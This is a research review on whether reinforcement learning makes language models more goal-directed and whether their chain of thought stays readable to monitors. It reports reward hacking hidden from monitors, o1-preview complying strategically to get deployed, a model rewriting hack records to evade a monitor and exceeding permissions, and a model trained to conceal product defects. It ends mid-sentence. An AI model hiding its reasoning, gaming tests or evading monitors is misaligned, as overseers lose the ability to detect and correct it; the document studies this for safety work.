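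Critics can accept all this and still deny that it is dangerous. A language model that is goal-directed in this sense may pursue whatever goal its prompt sets. If a user asks it to repair a program, it works persistently on the repair, but the user can end that by typing "stop". The argument for danger requires goals that users can't change, and the ability to finish long tasks doesn't show that models have such goals.

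MIRI replies that the machinery is the same in both cases, and that what looks like "power-seeking" in one context would be "good hustle" in another. A model that has learned to get past whatever blocks its work may not treat a refused permission differently from a crashed server. But developers can train for the distinction, so whether a model learns it is an empirical question. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge some uncertainty about how much drive hard problems require. They think curing Alzheimer's might need only some simple drug discoveries, whereas curing ageing would need a dogged, strategic AI.

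### From training to other situations

Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy to evolution to argue that dispositions carry over to new circumstances. Natural selection favoured humans who persistently pursued hot meals, sharper axes and attractive mates, because such people left more descendants. It gave them these separate desires but no overriding desire for descendants. The desires persisted when circumstances changed, and people with birth control now act on them without leaving descendants. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, they predict that an AI's odd behaviour at the margins will likewise become prominent in new surroundings.

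Companies train models on many kinds of task at once, which makes a general disposition more likely. Every task reinforces a habit that helps on all of them, such as looking for what the scorer accepts, while only one kind of problem reinforces a trick specific to it. This weakens the objection that the programs which score tasks are too narrow, compared with natural selection, to produce a general drive. A program that checks maths answers may, by itself, teach a model only habits for maths problems. Training on a wide mix of tasks also strengthens the ordinary habits of doing each task well.

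Training after a model has learned from text also leaves it fairly close to where it started, partly because some methods penalise it for moving away from a reference copy. Byrnes himself makes this point with invented figures for a hard proof. A model would write the proof correctly with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after learning from text, 1% after training on ratings and 30% after reinforcement learning on correct answers. Learning from text therefore accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten by which the probability rises. Like sceptics of both effects, Byrnes thinks later training mostly favours some existing patterns over others. He expects this to protect current models, but says concern should rise if reinforcement learning grows enough to change the balance.

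Pachocki thinks that enough training can wear this protection away. A model's thoughts may generally seem aligned at first because of the text it learned from. But if a developer trains it hard enough on very difficult objectives, he writes, it can learn motivated reasoning, bending those thoughts as needed to achieve the goal. For instance, an agent that has learned to stay within the limits of an exercise might conclude that any server it needs must be part of the exercise. This would make monitoring harder, because the reasoning would be legible and would even look conscientious. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, which gives the claim some weight, but he supports it only by saying that "we likely saw" such behaviour in cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

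### Turner's objection that reward is not the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce a reward optimiser. He defines this as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. He is disputing an assumption behind some arguments for danger, that a model trained by reward will come to seek reward.

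Turner's example is a robot whose reward button is pressed whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While it works, its computation is about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens the computation that recognises rubbish and picks it up. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but it has no reason to seize the button, because nothing has strengthened a tendency to seek reward itself. Turner argues that selection for high reward doesn't change this, because it selects just as strongly for anything that accompanies reward. For example, if the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, the training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours earning reward.

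Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from rewards. These include Group Relative Policy Optimization. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

Turner has since revised part of his case on his website, TurnTrout. In 2022 he thought that agents would know nothing about reward early in training, so training could not reinforce a desire for it. He now accepts that language models already understand reward when reinforcement learning begins, and he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did before. He still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. He cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude step by step towards altering its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of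 33,000 trials. He also distinguishes reward-seeking from common reward hacking, such as hard-coding the answers to tests.

Turner's objection weakens the idea that models will crave reward, but it does much less to weaken the claim that they will pursue outcomes. His robot learns to steer towards a future in which the rubbish is in the bin, in a broad range of situations. Turner even expects it to leave the button alone, because pressing it might change what the robot pursues, and less rubbish would then get put away. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he cites evolution as a process that selected for one thing and produced creatures that want others, but he disagrees with them about how dangerous the resulting goals are likely to be.

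### Reasons to resist interference

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources or staying in operation. MIRI explains it with an AI that has the goal of moving a ball up a hill. A person in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. An attempt to change the AI's goal or switch it off is also an obstacle, because the ball would then probably stay where it is. The AI does not need an instinct for self-preservation to act against these obstacles.

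MIRI adds that a system is liable to treat anything that could interfere with its goal as a threat. An overseer who reads a model's plans and blocks some of them interferes in this way, so a sufficiently strategic model would have a reason to keep those plans out of its chain of thought. Even if models don't hide their reasoning strategically, MIRI warns that developers who reject models with dangerous-looking thoughts may drive those thoughts "underground", much as OpenAI did when it penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat.

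Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, saw a simple form of strategic compliance in o1-preview. Its researchers strongly nudged the model to pursue a goal, then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. When the model also found evidence that it would be deployed only if it complied, it sometimes chose the option the developers wanted. OpenAI quotes reasoning in which the model planned to return to maximising economic growth once deployed. Because the researchers supplied the goal and the conflict, the test is stronger evidence that the model can comply strategically than that it tends to. The model also wrote its plan where a monitor could read it.

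Philosophers have questioned whether the general thesis is true. Tarsney (2025) defends part of it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He represents an agent's final goals with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and draws the function at random to represent ignorance about those goals. Roughly, a means is convergent if an agent with random goals would more likely than not pursue it. A position's value to the agent is the highest expected utility the agent can get from there.

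Suppose one move would let an agent choose later among outcomes A, B and C, and another would leave it only A and B. The wider choice is at least as good whatever the agent wants. But if one move leads to a choice between A and B and the other to a choice between C and D, nobody can predict the agent's move without knowing its goals. Tarsney proves a general limit: no convergent instrumental goal, including power, ranks all the options an agent might face. He thinks the instrumental convergence thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would be well placed whatever its goal.

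Today's coding agents are far from that position. An agent that hid its reasoning might keep a plan from being blocked, but it might also do worse on a task that needs written steps, or prompt its developer to shut it down. Even if power is useful in general, we can't conclude from that whether hiding its reasoning or showing it would better serve the agent's goal.

Sharadin (2024) objects that a means promotes a goal only relative to the alternatives, and that extreme power often has no advantage over moderate power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that an AI far superior to humans could gain extreme power with little effort, and that this power would help with open-ended goals such as maximising pleasure. It would help much less with a limited goal such as having fun tonight. Passing a set of tests is also a limited goal, so their reply gives little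 reason to expect extreme power-seeking from a model whose only goal is to complete its current task.

Another objection is that reinforcement learning may produce competing habits rather than a single goal that power would help achieve. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a network trained this way can still learn to plan, and that planning is more flexible than habit. Even without planning, training keeps useful habits, which could include acquiring access or resources. This answer is partly convincing, since the model in the capture-the-flag episode acquired access even though no one showed that it had a lasting goal. But it gives more reason to expect local, opportunistic behaviour than a sustained effort to escape oversight.

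### What would count against each premise

A reward based only on outcomes reinforces any method that scores well, legitimate or not. This follows from the algorithm, so no experiment could refute it. The empirical question is how often training still rewards illegitimate methods after developers have fixed their tests and started grading conduct. If successive models became more competent through such training but cheated no more than before on new tasks with deliberate loopholes, Byrnes would be wrong that the added competence comes with more cheating.

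MIRI almost makes the link between long tasks and persistence true by definition. To test the link, researchers would have to measure persistence separately from success at long tasks, for example by how often a model works around an obstacle in a short task that it could easily abandon. If models became much better at long projects and this measure didn't rise, that would be evidence against the link.

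Whether dispositions carry over is an empirical question. Researchers could train a model by reinforcement on coding alone and compare it with the version from before that training on unrelated work. If the trained model were no more persistent and no more likely to break rules, that would be evidence against the premise. Turner proposes a separate test for reward-seeking. A model would have to choose a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time across diverse contexts, and try to influence the signal itself, without instructions or examples that taught it to. He predicts that nobody will find such a model, but even if he is right, models might still pursue outcomes in the way his robot does.

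The premise about resistance is partly philosophical, since we can work out whether power helps with most goals without observing a model. Experiments can test whether models act on such reasons. Researchers could compare versions of a model that had more or less outcome training. Each version would be given tasks that a monitor sometimes blocks, told what the monitor reads, and left a way to mislead it. If the versions with more outcome training pursued the tasks harder but misled the monitor no more often, that would be evidence against the premise, even if power is useful for almost any goal.

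## The case that the effect depends on what training rewards

A third group of researchers thinks that reinforcement learning has no fixed effect on how well an overseer can read a model's reasoning. They expect a model graded only on its results to differ from one also graded on its reasoning, even after the same amount of training. So they want to know how a training run's rewards affect the chain of thought. A reward can have a direct effect, by depending on what the chain of thought contains, or an indirect one, by depending on something else the same model writes.

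### Penalising the reasoning

In the coding example, suppose that two of eight attempts exploit the tests, one after announcing the exploit and one without mentioning it, while the other six fail without cheating. If the developer rewards only passed tests, both exploits get an advantage of +1.73. Now suppose that a monitor also reads the chain of thought, and any attempt in which it finds an intention to cheat gets no reward. The announced exploit then scores 0, like the failures. The silent exploit becomes the only success in the group, so its advantage rises to +2.65, while the announced one gets −0.38. The update therefore makes silent cheating more likely and announced cheating less likely.

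Baker and colleagues tried this on the coding tasks in which a model could edit the tests but had been told not to. They counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. They rewarded one model whenever its code passed, and another only when its code passed and GPT-4o, which read only the chain of thought, did not flag the attempt.

The penalised model cheated less than the other model and wrote more honest solutions. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the share of its cheating that GPT-4o caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical transcript, it considered a few ways to fix the problem, mentioned some functions to check, and then rewrote a test so it would pass.

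Detected cheating therefore fell much further than actual cheating. In an invented example, a model cheats in 50% of its attempts and the monitor catches 98% of those, so the developer sees cheating in 49% of attempts. After the penalty, the model cheats in 30% and the monitor catches 1% of those, so the developer sees cheating in 0.3%. The developer would think cheating had almost vanished, when it had fallen by two fifths.

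Baker and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a filter instead of a penalty, sampling up to 32 attempts from the unpenalised model until one passed the monitor. Early in training, the penalised model solved more tasks honestly than the filtered one and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the penalised model's cheating began to rise quickly, while cheating that got through the filter stayed rare. By the middle of training, however, the unpenalised model often failed to produce an acceptable attempt in 32 tries. A developer could apply the penalty and stop in time, but would need an independent measure of cheating to know when. The researchers had one because they had built the tasks around an exploit that a program could detect.

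The exploit was simple, and a monitor that could also see the model's actions would have noticed an edited test. By the necessity argument, more complicated cheating should be harder to hide.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a test that suggests how much repeated feedback helps a model evade a monitor. Anthropic had the model rewrite records of reward hacking to make them harder for the company's training monitor to detect. With one attempt at each record, the model reduced detection by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still flagged every hack often enough for it to count as a severe issue. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model brought about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic calls the second setting unrealistically adversarial because it does not train against this monitor. A developer who did would give the model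 far more than 50 rounds of feedback, though without the monitor's explanations.

Using a monitor only to find bugs in the training tasks applies a weaker pressure of the same kind. Baker and colleagues did this during OpenAI's main training run. They point out that fixing only the exploits a monitor can detect still lets the model learn the others, although they had found no evidence that this had happened.

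### Grading the answer

Grading only the answers can still change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. A habit learned in the answers can spread to the reasoning. The update also affects the reasoning directly, because every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Suppose a grader gives low scores to answers that admit to a shortcut, and these answers usually follow reasoning that mentions the shortcut. Training then makes both the admission and the mention less likely. Showing users a summary of the reasoning has a similar effect if the summary influences which of two answers they prefer.

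Bakker and Anwar cite 2026 experiments by Nathaniel Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which a model graded only on its outputs learned to obfuscate its reasoning, and also did so on tasks it had not trained on. A developer who grades answers in one domain could therefore lose the ability to monitor the model's reasoning in another domain too.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found that reasoning can become misleading even when training rewards only completing the task, not tone. They trained open models with 7 billion parameters on tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. On hard maths problems, the scoring program accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In another task, the models translated theorems into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The program tested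 only whether the translation compiled, so an empty statement passed. As training went on, the models wrote what looked like genuine reasoning, including correct intermediate steps, and then submitted an answer that exploited the flaw. A monitor that read the reasoning became much less accurate.

This is hard to reconcile with the unpenalised run by Baker and colleagues, in which rewarding results made the model more open about its cheating. A likely explanation is that editing a test suite takes more planning than writing a negative number, which takes none. The maths model's instructions also contained hints about the loophole, so it did not have to work out the trick in its written reasoning. If this is right, rewarding only outcomes keeps a model open about its cheating mainly when the cheating requires reasoning.

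Agents make the separation harder still. As Pachocki points out, developers have to supervise an agent's messages and actions, and an agent often thinks in those messages. If it tells a colleague that the tests still fail and that it will switch off a check, a grader who marks the message for professionalism is also marking a plan. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put considerably less of their reasoning in the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. He suspects the main cause is that Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its thinking and its output, and sometimes thinks in the output, where training grades it. He has no measurement to support this.

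### Penalising length

Long reasoning takes a lot of compute, so developers have a reason to shorten it. Baker and colleagues warned that a length penalty could push reasoning out of the text and into the model's internal activations, though in early 2025 they had not seen this cause problems.

Bakker and Anwar measured the effect on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They had a language model grade coverage and legibility on the 0-to-4 scale of Emmons and colleagues, and combined the two grades into a single score. After 200 training steps with a length penalty, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 3.96 to 3.87 on the broader MMLU-Pro exam. These losses are modest, but on other tasks the same kind of penalty has made reasoning almost useless to a monitor.

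### When two rewards conflict

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict which rewards will do such damage. They divide a model's reward into a part that depends only on the output, which determines what the model has to compute, and a part that depends only on the chain of thought, which determines which words it may use there. The developer then asks whether any text could both score well on the chain-of-thought reward and accurately describe the computation.

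| Relation between the rewards | Example of a reasoning reward | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict: no text can do both | A penalty for mentioning an exploit that the tests reward | Falls |
| Orthogonal: some text can do both | A reward for writing in capital letters | None |
| Aligned: text that scores well also leads to better answers | A reward for sound steps in a derivation | Rises |

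A model required to write in capitals can still write "I AM GOING TO HACK THE UNIT TESTS", but if training penalizes mentioning the hack, the model loses reward by writing that.

The researchers tested the scheme on two tasks. In one, the model inserted a backdoor into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model tracked a series of coin flips, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coins. A strict length penalty in the coin task made the model use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. As the scheme predicted, monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for the models to learn, so some earlier experiments that applied pressure may have found no obfuscation because they stopped too soon.

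The scheme separated harmful rewards from harmless ones well. The experiments give less support to the claim that aligned rewards improve monitorability, since monitorability only stayed high under those rewards. Both tasks were also small and built for the experiments.

The scheme assumes that the reasoning starts out open and that the model needs it for the task. It therefore doesn't cover the misleading reasoning that Anwar and colleagues observed, where nobody rewarded the reasoning text, so the output reward had nothing to conflict with. The scheme is also hard to apply, because a penalty for mentioning exploits is harmful only if the tests have an exploit. To classify the penalty correctly, a developer would have to know about flaws that nobody may have found yet.

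One way to avoid this is to remove the reward for the misbehaviour. When early internal use of Mythos Preview showed it exceeding its permissions, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this and gave no reward for completing the work, so the model got no reward for exceeding its permissions covertly either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a related precaution from the summer of 2026, a monitor for high-risk training tasks that the company modified so that models would have no incentive to evade it.

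### Reasoning that developers graded by accident

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had unintentionally graded the chain of thought while training some of its recent models. Some of the language models it used to score attempts could see the reasoning. OpenAI discovered this when it built a system to detect such grading and ran it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside review that drew on discussions with OpenAI staff, discusses two of the models, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of attempts.

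OpenAI concluded that the grading had probably not harmed monitorability much. It found no detectable difference between the scores given by graders that saw the reasoning and those given by graders that did not. The models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, it put pressure on properties of the reasoning, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and these properties did not change substantially. All but one of those experiments involved more affected attempts than any released model had.

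Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for OpenAI's measurements to detect. Suppose that the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and that the grader penalized it only in those attempts. The penalty would then apply to 15 attempts per million (the review gives ten times as many, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model could learn to stop mentioning those goals while its monitorability score stayed the same.

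Such a small share might still be enough, because the training runs are so large. Redwood suggests that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them came from affected attempts, and seeing the reasoning changed the grade in 1% of those, the grading would have put pressure on 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the grading made the models suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or similar things. Even then, it thinks the reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do damage, but developers would have lost evidence about the models' goals.

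These results fit the view that grading changes reasoning only to the extent that the grade depends on the reasoning. They are a weak test of that view, because the grades seem to have depended very little on the reasoning.

Anthropic reported a larger exposure, in which an error let the code that computes rewards see the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In a separate test, the model did just as well on mathematics problems when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with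 a paraphrase. That is evidence against a hidden code in the wording, at least in mathematics, but the test would not detect reasoning that the model left out.

Redwood Research counts this as the third such incident at Anthropic. The first involved Claude Opus 4, when the company seems to have had no clear policy. Anthropic (2025) then added a statement to its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 that it was continuing its practice of not training on the chain of thought. The second incident was a smaller error in Opus 4.6, which exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Webull reports that Anthropic later estimated the leakage at 2.7% of episodes or more for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that it hopes to reduce this to below 0.1%.

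A company can therefore intend not to grade reasoning and still do so for months. Redwood Research thinks that inspecting the reward code's input in 100 random episodes would probably have caught the larger error, since about eight of those inputs would have contained reasoning. It also suggests altering only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and checking whether the reward changes, a test that a program could run at scale.

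### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

If some rewards can make reasoning less informative, others might make it more informative. Anwar and colleagues propose one based on mutual information, which here measures how much the chain of thought helps to predict the output beyond what the question alone does.

The training algorithm already makes a group of attempts at each question, which provides the comparison. For each attempt, the model calculates how probable its answer is after its own reasoning, and how probable the same answer is on average after all the reasoning in the group:

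score = log P(answer | own reasoning) − log (average of P(answer | reasoning) over the group)

Suppose that in one of four attempts, the model plans in its chain of thought to return the expected test values, then submits a function that does so. That function might have a probability of 0.8 after this chain of thought and 0.1 after each of the other three, which describe honest solutions. The average is 0.275, so the score is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If all four chains of thought described an honest solution and the cheating function was equally probable after each, the score would be zero. The researchers also divide by the length of the answer, so that the model can't raise the score by writing more.

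The score doesn't depend on any particular kind of misbehaviour, so nobody has to label examples of cheating. For the same reason, a high score doesn't guarantee that a monitor can detect cheating. For example, reasoning that reveals which variable names a program will use is informative about the output, but doesn't help a monitor tell whether the program cheats. Anwar and colleagues prove that some mutual information is necessary for the reasoning to help a monitor, but not sufficient.

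They tested the new reward on the maths and Lean tasks and on short Python exercises with two visible tests and one hidden test. In each case the model also had an incentive to fool a monitor. Without the new reward, the model on the Python exercises cheated less for about 400 steps, then learned to mislead the monitor and went back to cheating. With the new reward, cheating gradually disappeared from the Python exercises and never became established in the maths tasks. Cheating on the Lean task fell but remained common enough to be a problem.

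### Repairing reasoning

Bakker and Anwar turned this reward into a separate training stage that can follow any other and uses no task reward or monitor. Chains of thought above a cut-off within each group earn no extra reward, so the stage concentrates on the least informative ones. It also limits how far the model can change the answers it gives after a particular chain of thought, which discourages the model from giving words a private meaning.

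They first tried to undo the effects of the length penalty. On GPQA-Diamond, the extra stage recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the token savings. On the AIME mathematics exam, it recovered only 24% of the lost score, well short of the "most or all" claimed in the paper's summary.

They then took a small model that had learned to cheat on the Python exercises and to hide the cheating from a monitor, and applied the stage to it with and without the limit on changed answers.

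| Model | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass honestly | Cheating the monitor catches | Other attempts it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repair without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repair with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Repair without the limit had the best results on cheating, but it replaced most of the cheating with failures and only a little with honest solutions. About 69% of that model's attempts failed outright, compared with about 2.5% before the repair. With the limit, cheating that the monitor missed fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, and honest passes more than quadrupled.

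Most of this improvement came from a change in behaviour. After the repair, the model began to write the kind of reasoning that had already led it to correct code before. Bakker and Anwar call this replacement, and distinguish it from revelation, in which a model keeps doing the same thing but discloses it. An overseer might welcome either, but after replacement, a developer who wants to know what the earlier model was doing can learn little from the new one.

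For the third test, the researchers reproduced an experiment by Reilly Haskins and colleagues that trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents. These taught it to conceal product defects from customers, and described a monitor that would have it shut down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. Before this training, the model denied defects in less than 1% of the relevant conversations. Afterwards, it denied them in 56%, and the monitor caught only 40% of the denials, even though the documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning. After the repair, the model denied defects in 25%, and the monitor caught 93% of those denials. This experiment counts somewhat against the view that the effect depends on what training rewards, because the training changed how openly the model reasoned without rewarding or penalising anything in its reasoning.

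The method also helped models that nobody had damaged. After Bakker and Anwar applied it to a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, two monitors became better at predicting from partial reasoning whether the model would answer harmful requests. On one benchmark, the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe answers rose from about 62% to 72%. But Bakker and Anwar have tested the method only on models under controlled conditions, and have not yet shown that it works on concealment that arises on its own in a stronger agent.

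### Whether such training teaches a model to please its reader

A reward for readable reasoning could produce the problem it is meant to solve if the model learns what a reader likes to see. Scores for style and completeness look especially easy to satisfy this way. When Anwar and colleagues had a language model grade their final models, legibility was above 3.9 out of 4 under every combination of rewards, including those that had taught the model to deceive its monitor. In the maths task, adding pressure from the monitor raised the coverage grade from 2.1 to 3.3, while the monitor's accuracy fell. The mutual-information reward also brought coverage to about 3.3, but with an accurate monitor. A judge that looked only for clear and complete-looking reasoning could barely have told the misleading model from the one trained with the mutual-information reward. The recovery from the length penalty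 rests on grades of this type, so it is weaker evidence than the Python exercise results, where a hidden test revealed the cheating.

Rewarding mutual information between the reasoning and the answer avoids part of the problem because no outside reader scores the reasoning. Polite or conscientious reasoning gets no reward unless it makes the answer easier to predict. But the model itself predicts the answer, so the reward could favour text that only the model can interpret. The limit on changed answers discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

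A model could also raise its score by copying its answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues looked for this by telling GPT-OSS-120B that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of its chains of thought that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% with ordinary instructions to 55%, and the average score rose by about a quarter. The researchers consider the difference in scores unimportant, and a judge found explicit attempts to game the reward in only about 1% of cases. Still, the model changed what it wrote when it was told what the evaluator favoured, and more capable models may work that out without being told.

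Even if nobody games the reward, it covers only what shows up in the output. A model earns no reward for mentioning a goal it isn't yet acting on, because the mention doesn't help predict its current answer. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply when an overseer wants to learn about the model itself, such as whether it understands its situation. This training could therefore make a cheating program easier to spot without bringing back the rare admissions about goals that Redwood fears OpenAI's graders may have suppressed.

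## The case that both effects are smaller than claimed

Sceptics of both claims doubt both that written reasoning gives overseers much insight and that outcome rewards make models pursue goals much harder. Their evidence comes from two mostly separate lines of research. One tests whether what influenced an answer appears in the chain of thought. The other looks at how much reinforcement learning changes what a model can do, and at whether the model's failures look like the pursuit of a goal.

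### Hints that models use without mentioning

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), by Fazl Barez and colleagues, objects to treating a chain of thought as an explanation of what the model did. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built on chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among medical AI papers, 16 of 42 did so. They still see value in reading the reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but warn against relying on it alone.

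Most of the evidence for this view comes from hint tests, such as the Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. A typical hint is a remark, added to a multiple-choice question, that a Stanford professor favours answer B. In the same study, Yanda Chen and colleagues rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints but in most settings seldom mentioned them, although the training did not penalise them for mentioning hints. Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, and neither does exploiting the maths loophole in the previous section.

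How often a model acknowledges using a hint depends heavily on the details of the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8% instead of 39%. Its hints were more explicit, its judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model may have changed between the tests. Some of the apparent omissions may also be lucky guesses. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 science questions twice without hints, and the model corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers on the second try. In a hint test, those 16 corrections could have looked like unacknowledged uses of a hint. Chen and colleagues corrected for guessing but assumed that the model guessed evenly among the options, and a model that has ruled out two wrong options will guess right more often.

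A low rate also doesn't show that reasoning training has had little effect, because that requires a comparison with models that haven't had the training. James Chua and Owain Evans made this comparison in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), and found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often. So the hint tests support the sceptics on how much reasoning models leave out, but not on whether the training made this better or worse.

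The test is harder to run on newer models. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 used the clues much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all, which made Anthropic's assessments less informative. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes that conclusion.

### Harder clues leave more of a trace

In August 2025 METR replied with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. It reproduced Anthropic's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then pointed out that the three types of clue it had copied from Anthropic were so simple that the models could get the answer from them without any written reasoning.

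METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a software log that gave the answer as the number of characters in a sentence plus 4,002. The questions were maths problems with whole-number answers, and METR kept only those that the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then got one right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

METR counted reasoning as faithful in a relaxed sense if it either showed every major step of working out the clue or acknowledged using a clue. For example, a model would pass if it wrote that it had dreamt it should multiply 8 by 2, and then added 7 as the clue required. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed. But when METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues, because they often showed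 the steps without saying where the steps came from.

A monitor may be able to detect that a model used a clue even if the model doesn't admit it. METR gave OpenAI's o3 each maths problem with the model's reasoning and answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had really solved the problem. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others, which gives a product score of about 0.96. It still caught 99% when the clue was trivial, although the models often failed the faithfulness test in those cases. Presumably o3 could tell because the reasoning reached the right answer without containing a solution.

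These detection rates are probably too high. METR had to instruct the models to use the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time, and the instruction made the reasoning look odd. The runs with clues also used problems the model couldn't solve, while the runs without clues used problems it could, so o3 may have detected that difference. Expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their use of clues. One prompt made the model talk like a caveman who felt the answers in trees and stars, but the model still wrote out the arithmetic. METR didn't train any model to hide its reasoning, and says its results can't show that the models lack the ability.

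Tests with harder cues also reveal little about whether a model is inclined to conceal its use of them. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* points out that a model may ignore a complicated cue because it can't decode it or because it is less willing to follow it, and that the test can't distinguish between these reasons. A model could also follow very few cues but hide it every time. Its overall rate of hidden cue-following would then be low, but a monitor would still miss the cases that mattered.

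### Influence without mention

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, question whether failing to mention a hint makes reasoning unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that influenced a computation, so the reasoning may be accurate but incomplete. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer.

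They then measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the reasoning. Suppose a model gives answer B a 10% probability without the hint or any reasoning influenced by it. The researchers then keep the hint out of the question but insert reasoning the model wrote with the hint present. If the probability of B rises to 40%, the extra 30 points must have come through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the professor. For the professor hint, this indirect effect was clearly above zero for every small model and dataset. When the hint was a line of metadata stating the answer, most of its influence bypassed the reasoning.

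Zaman and Srivastava's other main result is weaker than it looks. They sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. With 16 responses, one model reached nearly 90% for the professor hint, while the other two stayed below 50%. But this chance can't fall as the number of responses grows, and a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time would reach about 89% with 16 independent tries. They reply that the rate hardly rose for the other two kinds of hint, so the small models seem unable to mention those hints, rather than just unlikely to. That is a fair point about why the models leave hints out, but it doesn't help an overseer much, because the overseer has to judge the one response that the model acted on.

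In their medical tasks, Bürger and colleagues also found influence passing through reasoning that didn't mention it. They counted this as a failure of monitorability, whereas Zaman and Srivastava count it in favour of faithfulness. Both can be right, because reasoning can produce the answer without showing a reader what shaped it.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information could sway some of the many small choices a model makes as it reasons, while each step still looks plausible. This could bias a hiring decision, but the post argues that it wouldn't allow complex scheming, because a misaligned model would have to pursue its aims with only the little thinking it could do outside its written reasoning. When a model uses a hint without mentioning it, that is good evidence that a monitor can't rule out a simple bias by reading the reasoning, but it is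 poor evidence that the model has a hidden plan.

### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens them

Sceptics also argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. If so, the training is less likely to create a new drive towards goals, because it mainly strengthens habits the model had already picked up from text.

The standard test is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

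pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With *k* = 1 this measures reliability. With a large *k* it measures whether the model can find a solution at all. An invented example with two problems shows how training could improve one and worsen the other:

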